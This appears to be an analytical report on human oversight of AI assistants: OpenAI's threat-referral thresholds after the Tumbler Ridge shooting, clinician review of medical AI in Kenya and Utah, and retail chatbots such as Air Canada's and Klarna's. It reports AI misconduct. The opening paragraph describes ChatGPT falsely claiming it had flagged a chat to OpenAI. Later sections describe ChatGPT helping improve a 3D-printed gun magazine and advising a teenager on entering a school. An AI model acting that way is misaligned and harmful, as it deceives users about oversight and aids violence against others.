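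A user may also believe that help is coming when nobody has read the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the long chats of a man named Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A pharmacy customer told the same thing might wait for a call instead of going to hospital. The assistant should therefore promise a human response only after other software confirms that the case has reached the queue.

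### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some employees took this as a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the police, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, which summarised an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company closed the account for breaking its usage policy. Its vice president Ann O'Leary later said that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for alerting the police.

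Van Rootselaar continued using ChatGPT on a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes material from her chat history. In September she asked how to test a gun magazine, and ChatGPT explained. A week later she uploaded a photo of a magazine she had 3D-printed, which ChatGPT called "super cute". About six weeks after that, she said the spring was failing, and ChatGPT offered to work out a better one.

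On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, news outlets revealed that OpenAI had known of the first account. Early reports included Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026) set out OpenAI's response in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It had since revised its referral criteria to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police,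 better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

### Why eight months' warning did not help

OpenAI's test in June 2025 was whether an attack was both credible and imminent. Under the threshold rule, the decision to escalate depends on how probable the harm is and how much of it a warning could prevent. How soon the harm may come should mainly determine how fast the operator acts. A credible threat with no date leaves more time to investigate, and in this case there were almost eight months. Imminence is some evidence that harm is probable, since a person who has picked a day is more likely to act than one with vague fantasies. But requiring it will exclude people whose plans are real but slow to develop. OpenAI's revised criteria keep the word "imminent", although the company now applies them more flexibly.

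Closing the account did little to protect anyone, because it didn't alert anyone outside OpenAI to the danger and the user could sign up again. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people to open a new account after a ban. A ban can also make matters worse if the operator can no longer monitor someone it had reason to watch.

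O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun work on the new criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which may mean before the shooting. She did not mention any new review of accounts that the company had already closed. An operator that lowers its threshold should apply the new one to recent cases as well as future ones, so that it doesn't continue to miss people who fell just short of the old one.

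There is also a dispute about who made the decision. On 2 September 2026, people who were present at the shooting filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. They allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, a team responsible for the company's reputation made the decision, even though other people bore almost all the risk.

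OpenAI had other cases that looked at least as alarming as the one it decided not to report in June 2025, so the deaths that followed are not enough to judge that decision by. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who came home from school and role-played shooting his teachers and classmates with ChatGPT. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photos of cheerleaders he imagined killing. OpenAI did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. This does not show that OpenAI was right not to report him, because a 5% chance of a massacre would justify a referral even though 19 in 20 such cases would end without one. A fair test of the reporting threshold would follow up all the cases near it.

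ChatGPT's replies were a separate failure in both cases. It reportedly played along with the Texas teenager for hours and advised him on where to enter the building. Reviewers could not undo that advice. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could soon end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

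### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to discuss roughly ten cases and agree on criteria for contacting the police. The company was typically making 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mint summarises. Its investigators wanted to make many more, while its lawyers, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for more privacy.

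OpenAI disclosed in a post on 30 October that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The two figures come from different sources and may not count exactly the same thing, but a difference in counting would explain little of such a large increase.

The total is not enough to judge whether the new threshold is a good one. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no earlier quarter for comparison. If the police found a real plan in 150 of the 200 cases, OpenAI is probably still too reluctant to refer. If they found a real plan in only 2 cases, OpenAI may be right or too eager, depending on how the other 198 visits affected people. To estimate how many real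 threats it failed to refer, OpenAI would have to re-examine a sample of the cases its reviewers dismissed and of the conversations its software never flagged.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months but has not committed to publishing error rates in it. The first report should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

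OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day for violence. Software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint, but a reviewer who reads a violent story has to guess what its writer will do.

Some referrals have clearly led to action. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded the places she visited, planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *챗GPT에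 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said that he had not owned any guns. Because the man had named a target, a method and a deadline, OpenAI would probably have referred him even under strict criteria, so his case is weak evidence for the more flexible ones.

OpenAI cited a case from Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He was therefore arrested in June, so this referral is not one of the 200 from the third quarter. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's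 own reviewers are supposed to have, and might not have been able to tell whether a violent message was a plan or part of a story that ChatGPT was helping to write.

### What a lower threshold would cost

The Brazilian case shows how harmful a false alarm could be if the farmer turns out to be innocent. OpenAI has also warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

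Suppose an unnecessary police visit does $10,000 of harm, an attack does $10 million, and a referral prevents half of the attacks it concerns. A miss then costs $5 million on average, so OpenAI should call the police when the probability of an attack is above 0.2%. Near that threshold, the police would visit about 500 harmless people for each real attacker. If false alarms often led to weeks in custody and did $100,000 of harm each, the threshold would rise to about 2%, with about 50 harmless people for each attacker. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of referrals OpenAI makes should depend on how people are treated afterward.

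Human review affects users' privacy even when it doesn't lead to a police visit. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that many users were furious when OpenAI revealed that it reviews conversations and may report threats. People often treat the chatbot as a therapist or confidant. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes users who asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations confidential, apparently unaware that a contractor might read them. Those contractors were rating answers to improve the model, not looking for threats, but that difference may not matter to a worried user.

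Users who fear a report may stop mentioning dangerous thoughts. If 1% of the 560,000 people who show signs of a crisis each week kept quiet for this reason, 5,600 people a week would lose the chance to be steered towards help. By comparison, OpenAI made about 15 police referrals a week in the third quarter. The 1% is a guess, and many of those people would not have followed the advice. An operator would struggle to measure the real figure, because people who say nothing leave no record. They also give the detector nothing to flag, so lowering its threshold could make it miss more of the people it is meant to catch.

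A better detector avoids some of this trade-off. In November 2026, OpenAI announced one for images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express reports that in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than before and still found the same number of abusive ones, so reviewers had about half as many to check. Progress on threats of violence will probably be harder, because the evidence is often ambiguous even to experts.

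OpenAI could also add a step between closing an account and calling the police, like the same-day referral in the triage example from Nigeria. Trusted Contact gives OpenAI such an option for adults who may harm themselves, but it does not cover adults who threaten others. Extending it to them would carry a risk because the person notified may be a target. Van Rootselaar's first victims, for example, were her mother and brother. A safer step might be to have a threat assessment specialist contact the user or keep the case open for months after the account is closed.

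## Oversight in healthcare

OpenAI's reviewers see only the conversations that its software flags. Clinics often have a clinician look at everything an AI system produces, though not always in time to change what happens to the patient. These four systems differ mainly in when the clinician looks:

| System | What the clinician reviews | Who reviews it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Kenya | Warnings about the clinician's own notes | The clinician treating the patient | During the visit |
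| Google's guardrailed AMIE | A proposed diagnosis and treatment plan | A supervising physician | After the chat, before the patient gets any advice |
| AI-drafted replies to patients | A draft answer to a message | Whoever handles the clinic's inbox | Before sending, once someone opens the message |
| Doctronic in Utah | A decision to renew a prescription | A physician working for Doctronic | At first before the pharmacy gets the order, later afterwards |

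### Warnings during the visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a program that checks the officers' notes as they write them. Each time an officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes so far and responds in under three seconds on average.

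A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert signals a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Penda also relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because they were triggering so many red alerts. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

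In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits, without knowing which officers had the program. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, the latter being about one fewer per 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

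Installing the program achieved little by itself. During the first month, officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the program recorded but did not show. Penda then made the program faster, coached the officers and told each one how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% for these officers and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% after the coaching began.

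The colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment rating and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Even so, an officer who treated a green rating as approval would miss many mistakes.

### What the Kenyan trial found

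A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, focused on patients' health. It randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. *Nature Medicine* published the trial on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

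After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, which were more likely to include an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Perhaps many of the errors AI Consult prevented would not have affected how patients felt two weeks later.

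Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the program. A clinician will see a warning in a compulsory pop-up but may still not act on it.

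Neither result provides much evidence about emergencies. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes an individual success. An officer named Njeri heard a possible sign of a heart defect in an infant, and she credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

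Clinicians can judge the warnings a program shows them, but they have no way of noticing the ones it fails to show. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals use a program that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. During the covid-19 pandemic, its predictions became 7 percentage points worse. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* cites a study whose lead author said the program failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times. A routine technical check revealed the fault, although doctors had been using the program all along.

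### Approval before the patient gets advice

Google's AMIE is a research system that holds medical consultations by text. The guardrailed version asks about the patient's symptoms and history but does not give individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a physician must review and authorise before the patient receives advice. The physician need not be present during the chat, so one physician could supervise many consultations.

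*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this arrangement in simulated consultations. A group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restriction as AMIE. AMIE followed the restriction accurately and outperformed both groups, and the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations.

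The comparison somewhat favours AMIE, because physicians normally give advice during a consultation and have little practice at withholding it. The simulation also cannot show how long patients would wait in a busy clinic, or how carefully a physician would read a plan after reviewing dozens of others that day. A clinic using this design would have to exempt emergency advice from the approval step, since a patient with chest pressure cannot wait for approval.

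### Drafted replies and unread messages

Many American clinics let patients send messages through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. A clinician must press "send" before any reply goes out, so in principle this is one of the strictest forms of oversight.

AI-drafted replies to patients need checking. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Oncologists considered 58% of the drafts fit to send without changes. In about 7% of their assessments, they thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one assessment, death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

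Clinicians under time pressure may send such a draft anyway. In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians answered patients' messages using drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Other physicians showed the same automation bias with flawed diagnoses. Clinicians can therefore comply with a rule requiring their approval without reviewing the drafts much.

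Even a perfect draft can't help a patient until somebody opens the message. If a man describes chest pressure to his clinic at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a draft advising him to call an ambulance may sit in the inbox until Monday. Clinics usually ask patients not to report emergencies through the portal, but he won't realize this applies to him if he thinks he has indigestion. A clinic that already runs a language model on its inbox could have it assess each message on arrival and, if the message is urgent, send advice immediately and move it to the top of the queue. That would probably protect patients more than better drafts would.

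### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test AI, sets out the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

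A patient verifies her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they do not, or if the case is complicated, it passes the request to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

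The list covers about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The agreement excludes controlled substances, and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) also lists pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables as excluded. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company left out injectables for safety but hopes to add some later, such as diabetes medicines.

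Accounts of the review rule differ. Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics (2026) report that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement requires only the first 250 patients' orders, across all drugs, to be checked before they go to the pharmacy, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the rule the same way. With about 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so the system could pass this stage before anyone has seen how it handles most of them. By contrast, 250 correct renewals in a single class would, by the rule of three, put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%.

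Reports also conflict on the second phase, when Doctronic can send orders without prior approval. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, physicians will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases, and that random sampling continues in the third phase. If 10 of those 1,000 patients got a renewal they should not have had, a full review could find all 10, while a 10% sample would find about one.

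Reviewing afterwards is more defensible for renewals than for most medical decisions, because the patient has usually taken the medicine before and a pharmacist still handles the order before she gets it. The agreement requires Doctronic to label its renewals as AI-generated and allows pharmacists to refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. A review afterwards would be too late mainly when the patient's circumstances have changed, for example if she has become pregnant or started a drug that interacts with the old one.

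### The first results from Utah

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was still approving every order. Results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarises, show how often the physicians agreed with the system. If the percentages apply to 1,000 requests, they come out roughly like this:

| The system's decision | Requests | The physicians' view |
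|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first physician agreed in 655 cases and asked for more information in 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | The escalation was appropriate in 193 cases and overly cautious in 87 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. In about 22 of the 720 cases, neither physician thought the renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. The number of potentially wrong renewals is therefore between 22 and 65 per 1,000 requests, depending on which physician was right.

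These figures probably make the system look better than it is. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests because some escalations were overly cautious. But fewer than a third of the escalations were unnecessary, while the pharmacy chain's assistant raises more than ten false alarms for each real emergency, and even that rate is worthwhile given the costs of its errors. Doctronic should approve more requests only if the needless reviews this avoids would cost more than the additional wrong renewals.

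Three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the potential harm from its reported disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thinks they pose little risk to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because Utah planned to measure most of them in later phases.

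In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of it only after the launch. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and monitor the pilot strictly (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). They have since formed a joint working group with the board. Utah has kept expanding the programme. By October, it had pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two of the state's health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

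### Deadlines that depend on severity

Laws on medical devices set reporting deadlines by the severity of the harm. These are the limits for manufacturers, counted from the day they learn of the event:

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if it needs urgent action | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unexpected |

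American hospitals have 10 working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. This deadline doesn't help the first patient, but it can get a fault fixed sooner, so that it harms fewer people. The 10 days start only when somebody connects the harm with the device, which users and their doctors may never do.

Utah's agreement has a similar gap. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it "becomes aware" of, but the clause sets no deadline and does not require the company to follow up with patients. Monthly reports are frequent enough for agreement rates, but a month is a long time to leave the system running unchanged after a death.

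The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for triaging emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a clinician to approve every output.

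Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 after a death. Makers of medical devices mostly report under the device rules instead. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

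In the United States, the regulatory status of patient-facing language models is less clear. A 2016 law exempts some software from device regulation if it supports a health professional who can check the basis of its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could treat a chatbot that recommends treatment as a device. So far the FDA has not intervened in Utah. In January, it declined to comment and described the matter as outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. If Doctronic's system is not a device, the federal reporting deadlines do not apply to it, and the state's agreement is the main safeguard.

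### Whether healthcare always needs the strictest tier

The worst AI errors in healthcare can kill, but a clinician doesn't need to approve everything an AI system does, because much of what patients ask a clinic has nothing to do with medicine. Giving a patient the wrong appointment time, or the wrong reason for a $40 bill, can do about as much harm as sending a customer to a closed pharmacy. The patient is likely to notice the error, and the clinic can usually correct it.

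Clinicians' time is also scarce. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. He asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. In its application to Utah, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. The company benefits from that argument, but requiring a physician's approval leaves a patient worse off if their blood pressure tablets run out while they wait.

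Error costs can help a clinic decide which renewals need approval. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each approval takes $5 of a physician's time and the wait costs patients an average of $1 in missed doses. If 1 in 200 proposed renewals is wrong and physicians catch 80% of those, checking 1,000 renewals costs $6,000 and prevents four errors. Approval is then worthwhile if a wrong renewal does more than $1,500 of harm on average, which is probably true of a blood thinner but not of a hay fever tablet. This suggests setting the review rule for each drug instead of applying one rule to all 190. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach when it compares the risks of emergency, urgent and chronic care to decide whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full health record.

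The cost of review depends on who does it. Penda's officers were already seeing the patient, so a warning took them little extra time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, and the model cost about four cents per patient. A separate physician who reads each case from the beginning costs far more, so that kind of review is harder to justify for low-risk decisions.

A clinic should assign the tier by what a message contains, not by which department receives it. Suppose a patient asks the booking assistant for an earlier cardiology appointment because the pressure in his chest is getting worse. This looks like a routine request, and an assistant built only for scheduling might offer him an appointment next Tuesday. The clinic needs to check every booking message for signs of an emergency, although a nurse does not have to read them all.

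## Oversight in retail and customer service

A shop's assistant mostly answers questions about deliveries, returns, discounts and stock. If it gives a customer the wrong delivery date, she waits at home for a parcel that doesn't come, then complains, and the shop apologises and refunds the postage. Customers soon notice errors like this, and the shop can put them right at little cost. For most questions, a retailer can therefore let the assistant answer alone, fix what customers complain about and have staff read a sample of conversations. But small errors become expensive if the assistant keeps repeating them, and a few of the questions customers ask are as dangerous to get wrong as any that a clinic gets.

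### When a hand-off is worth the money

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return an opened face cream. Passing her to an adviser takes ten minutes of paid time, which costs $5 at $30 an hour. A wrong answer costs $20 on average in postage, a second enquiry and lost goodwill. The assistant should pass her to the adviser if its answer has more than a 25% chance (5/20) of being wrong. This threshold would be higher if she had to wait for the adviser.

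Ten minutes is realistic for some tasks. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal once needed that long, and about 15 screens, to issue a discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Advisers now type a prompt, and handling time has fallen by 64%, apparently by L'Oréal's own count. If hand-offs in the face cream example became 64% shorter, each would cost $1.80 and the threshold would fall to 9%. A retailer that makes its advisers faster should therefore have its assistant hand over more conversations, although it may prefer to employ fewer advisers.

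### One wrong answer given to thousands of customers

The threshold rule can't prevent an error that the assistant makes with confidence, such as one based on an outdated policy page. Suppose that in 500 of its 50,000 daily conversations, a retailer's assistant tells the customer that sale items can be returned, which the shop does not allow. One in ten of these customers relies on the answer and loses $30, so each wrong answer costs $3 on average. A hand-off to an adviser costs $5, so correcting one of these answers would cost more than it saved, even if the retailer knew the answer was wrong.

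The fault costs $1,500 a day in total, and complaints about it may be slow to arrive. Customers who are given the wrong returns policy find out only when they try to return something, unlike those given the wrong holiday hours, who find out when they arrive and the store is closed. If the first complaints arrive after three weeks, the assistant will have given the wrong answer 10,500 times, at a cost of $31,500.

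Sampling finds this kind of fault quickly because the wrong answer appears in 1% of conversations. If staff read 100 random conversations a day, they have a 95% chance of seeing it within three days. Each conversation takes two minutes to read, so the review costs about $100 a day, or $9,000 over 90 days. If one fault occurs in that time, finding it in a day or two instead of three weeks saves nearly $30,000. But reviewers have to compare each answer with the current policy, since a wrong answer can be polite and plausible.

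### Air Canada's chatbot

Retailers can undo most of the harm from a wrong policy answer by honouring it. Air Canada declined to do this, and the dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and the best-known ruling on a customer-service chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused a partial refund.

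The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (It seems to have added up the two fares wrongly. They come to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, so the damages were C$10 too low.)

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. A retailer therefore can't assume that linking to the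 correct policy will excuse a chatbot's error.

The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, but describes it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal the relevant text, so a company that produced a clear exclusion clause might do better.

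The airline was slow to find the fault. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, exchanged emails with the airline over the following months, and sent a screenshot of the chat on 5 February. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Other passengers who asked the same question in the 89 days between the conversation and that reply may have got the same answer.

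A human could have caught the error on the first day. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on 11 November, and an employee estimated the reduced fare. There is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could apply for it after the trip. Employees can't correct a mistake they don't know about, so a hand-off should include the chat transcript.

Legal liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent such errors when each customer loses little. Moffatt got the C$125 in fees back only by winning. Few people would risk that much to recover $30, so the retailer's customers in the sale-items example would probably bear most of the $31,500 loss.

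### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer-service assistant in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) claimed that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. OpenAI publishes the same volume and staffing figures on its website, but it supplies the underlying model, so it is not an independent source.

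The staffing figure is hard to interpret. If 700 agents each worked 160 hours a month, they would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, but Klarna says customers previously needed 11 minutes to resolve a problem. Both figures could be right if agents handled several chats at once or if the 11 minutes included waiting. In 2025, according to OODA Loop, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month and did the work of about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person, compared with 3,300 conversations per person in the first claim. An errand may not be the same as a conversation, but the comparison shows how much the staffing equivalent depends on what a company counts.

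None of these numbers is an error rate. Repeat inquiries may fall because the assistant solves more problems or because customers give up. Air Canada's chatbot would have looked successful by the same measures, because Moffatt got a quick answer and booked a flight that day.

Outside accounts of Klarna's service were less favourable. In 2025, Klarna started hiring human agents again and acknowledged that people often want to talk to a human, Finextra reports. Wilkins's *Company Regrets Replacing All Those Pesky Human Workers With AI* includes the line "What you end up having is lower quality" in its headline. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that summarises a report in The Guardian, says the hiring followed customer complaints about worse service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said that Klarna had "overpivoted"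 to AI, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). These accounts are evidence that some customers had a worse experience, but they don't measure how many.

Siemiatkowski denies that Klarna retreated. In November 2025 he claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna can expand its assistant and hire more people at the same time if the people take the harder cases. This was roughly its approach in 2026, when the assistant still handled most basic questions and a growing number of gig workers took the complex ones. CX Dive reports that Klarna recruits some of these workers from among its own customers and wants human help to be a "VIP experience". To limit costly errors, human help should go to the customers with the riskiest problems, regardless of their status.

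Klarna's accounts allow a rough check on the savings. Customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, according to Klarna (2026). Over the same period, the value of purchases rose by 18% and the number of active customers by 8%, so Klarna spent slightly less on this item per dollar of purchases but about 5% more per customer. The item covers more than the assistant, so the assistant's savings can't be calculated from it, but the increase suggests that adding more automation was no longer cutting the total bill.

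### Dangerous questions in an ordinary shop

A supermarket customer might ask whether a biscuit contains peanuts. Suppose a wrong "no" does $10,000 of harm on average, because most people who ask have an allergy and a few reactions are fatal. If a hand-off still costs $5, the assistant should answer alone only if the chance of error is below 0.05%. For the face cream, it could answer alone with a 25% chance of error.

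Handing this customer over to an adviser helps only if the adviser has better information than the assistant. If both use the same outdated product database, she is no safer. The assistant should instead show her the current ingredient list and tell her to check the packet, because manufacturers change their recipes.

An assistant may correctly tell a customer that a baby formula is safe, but that answer becomes wrong if the manufacturer recalls a batch the next day. A weekly review of sampled conversations would find the error too late for some babies, so the assistant should check the live recall list every time a customer asks whether a product is safe. The retailer should also search its recent conversations for customers who asked about the recalled product, and warn them.

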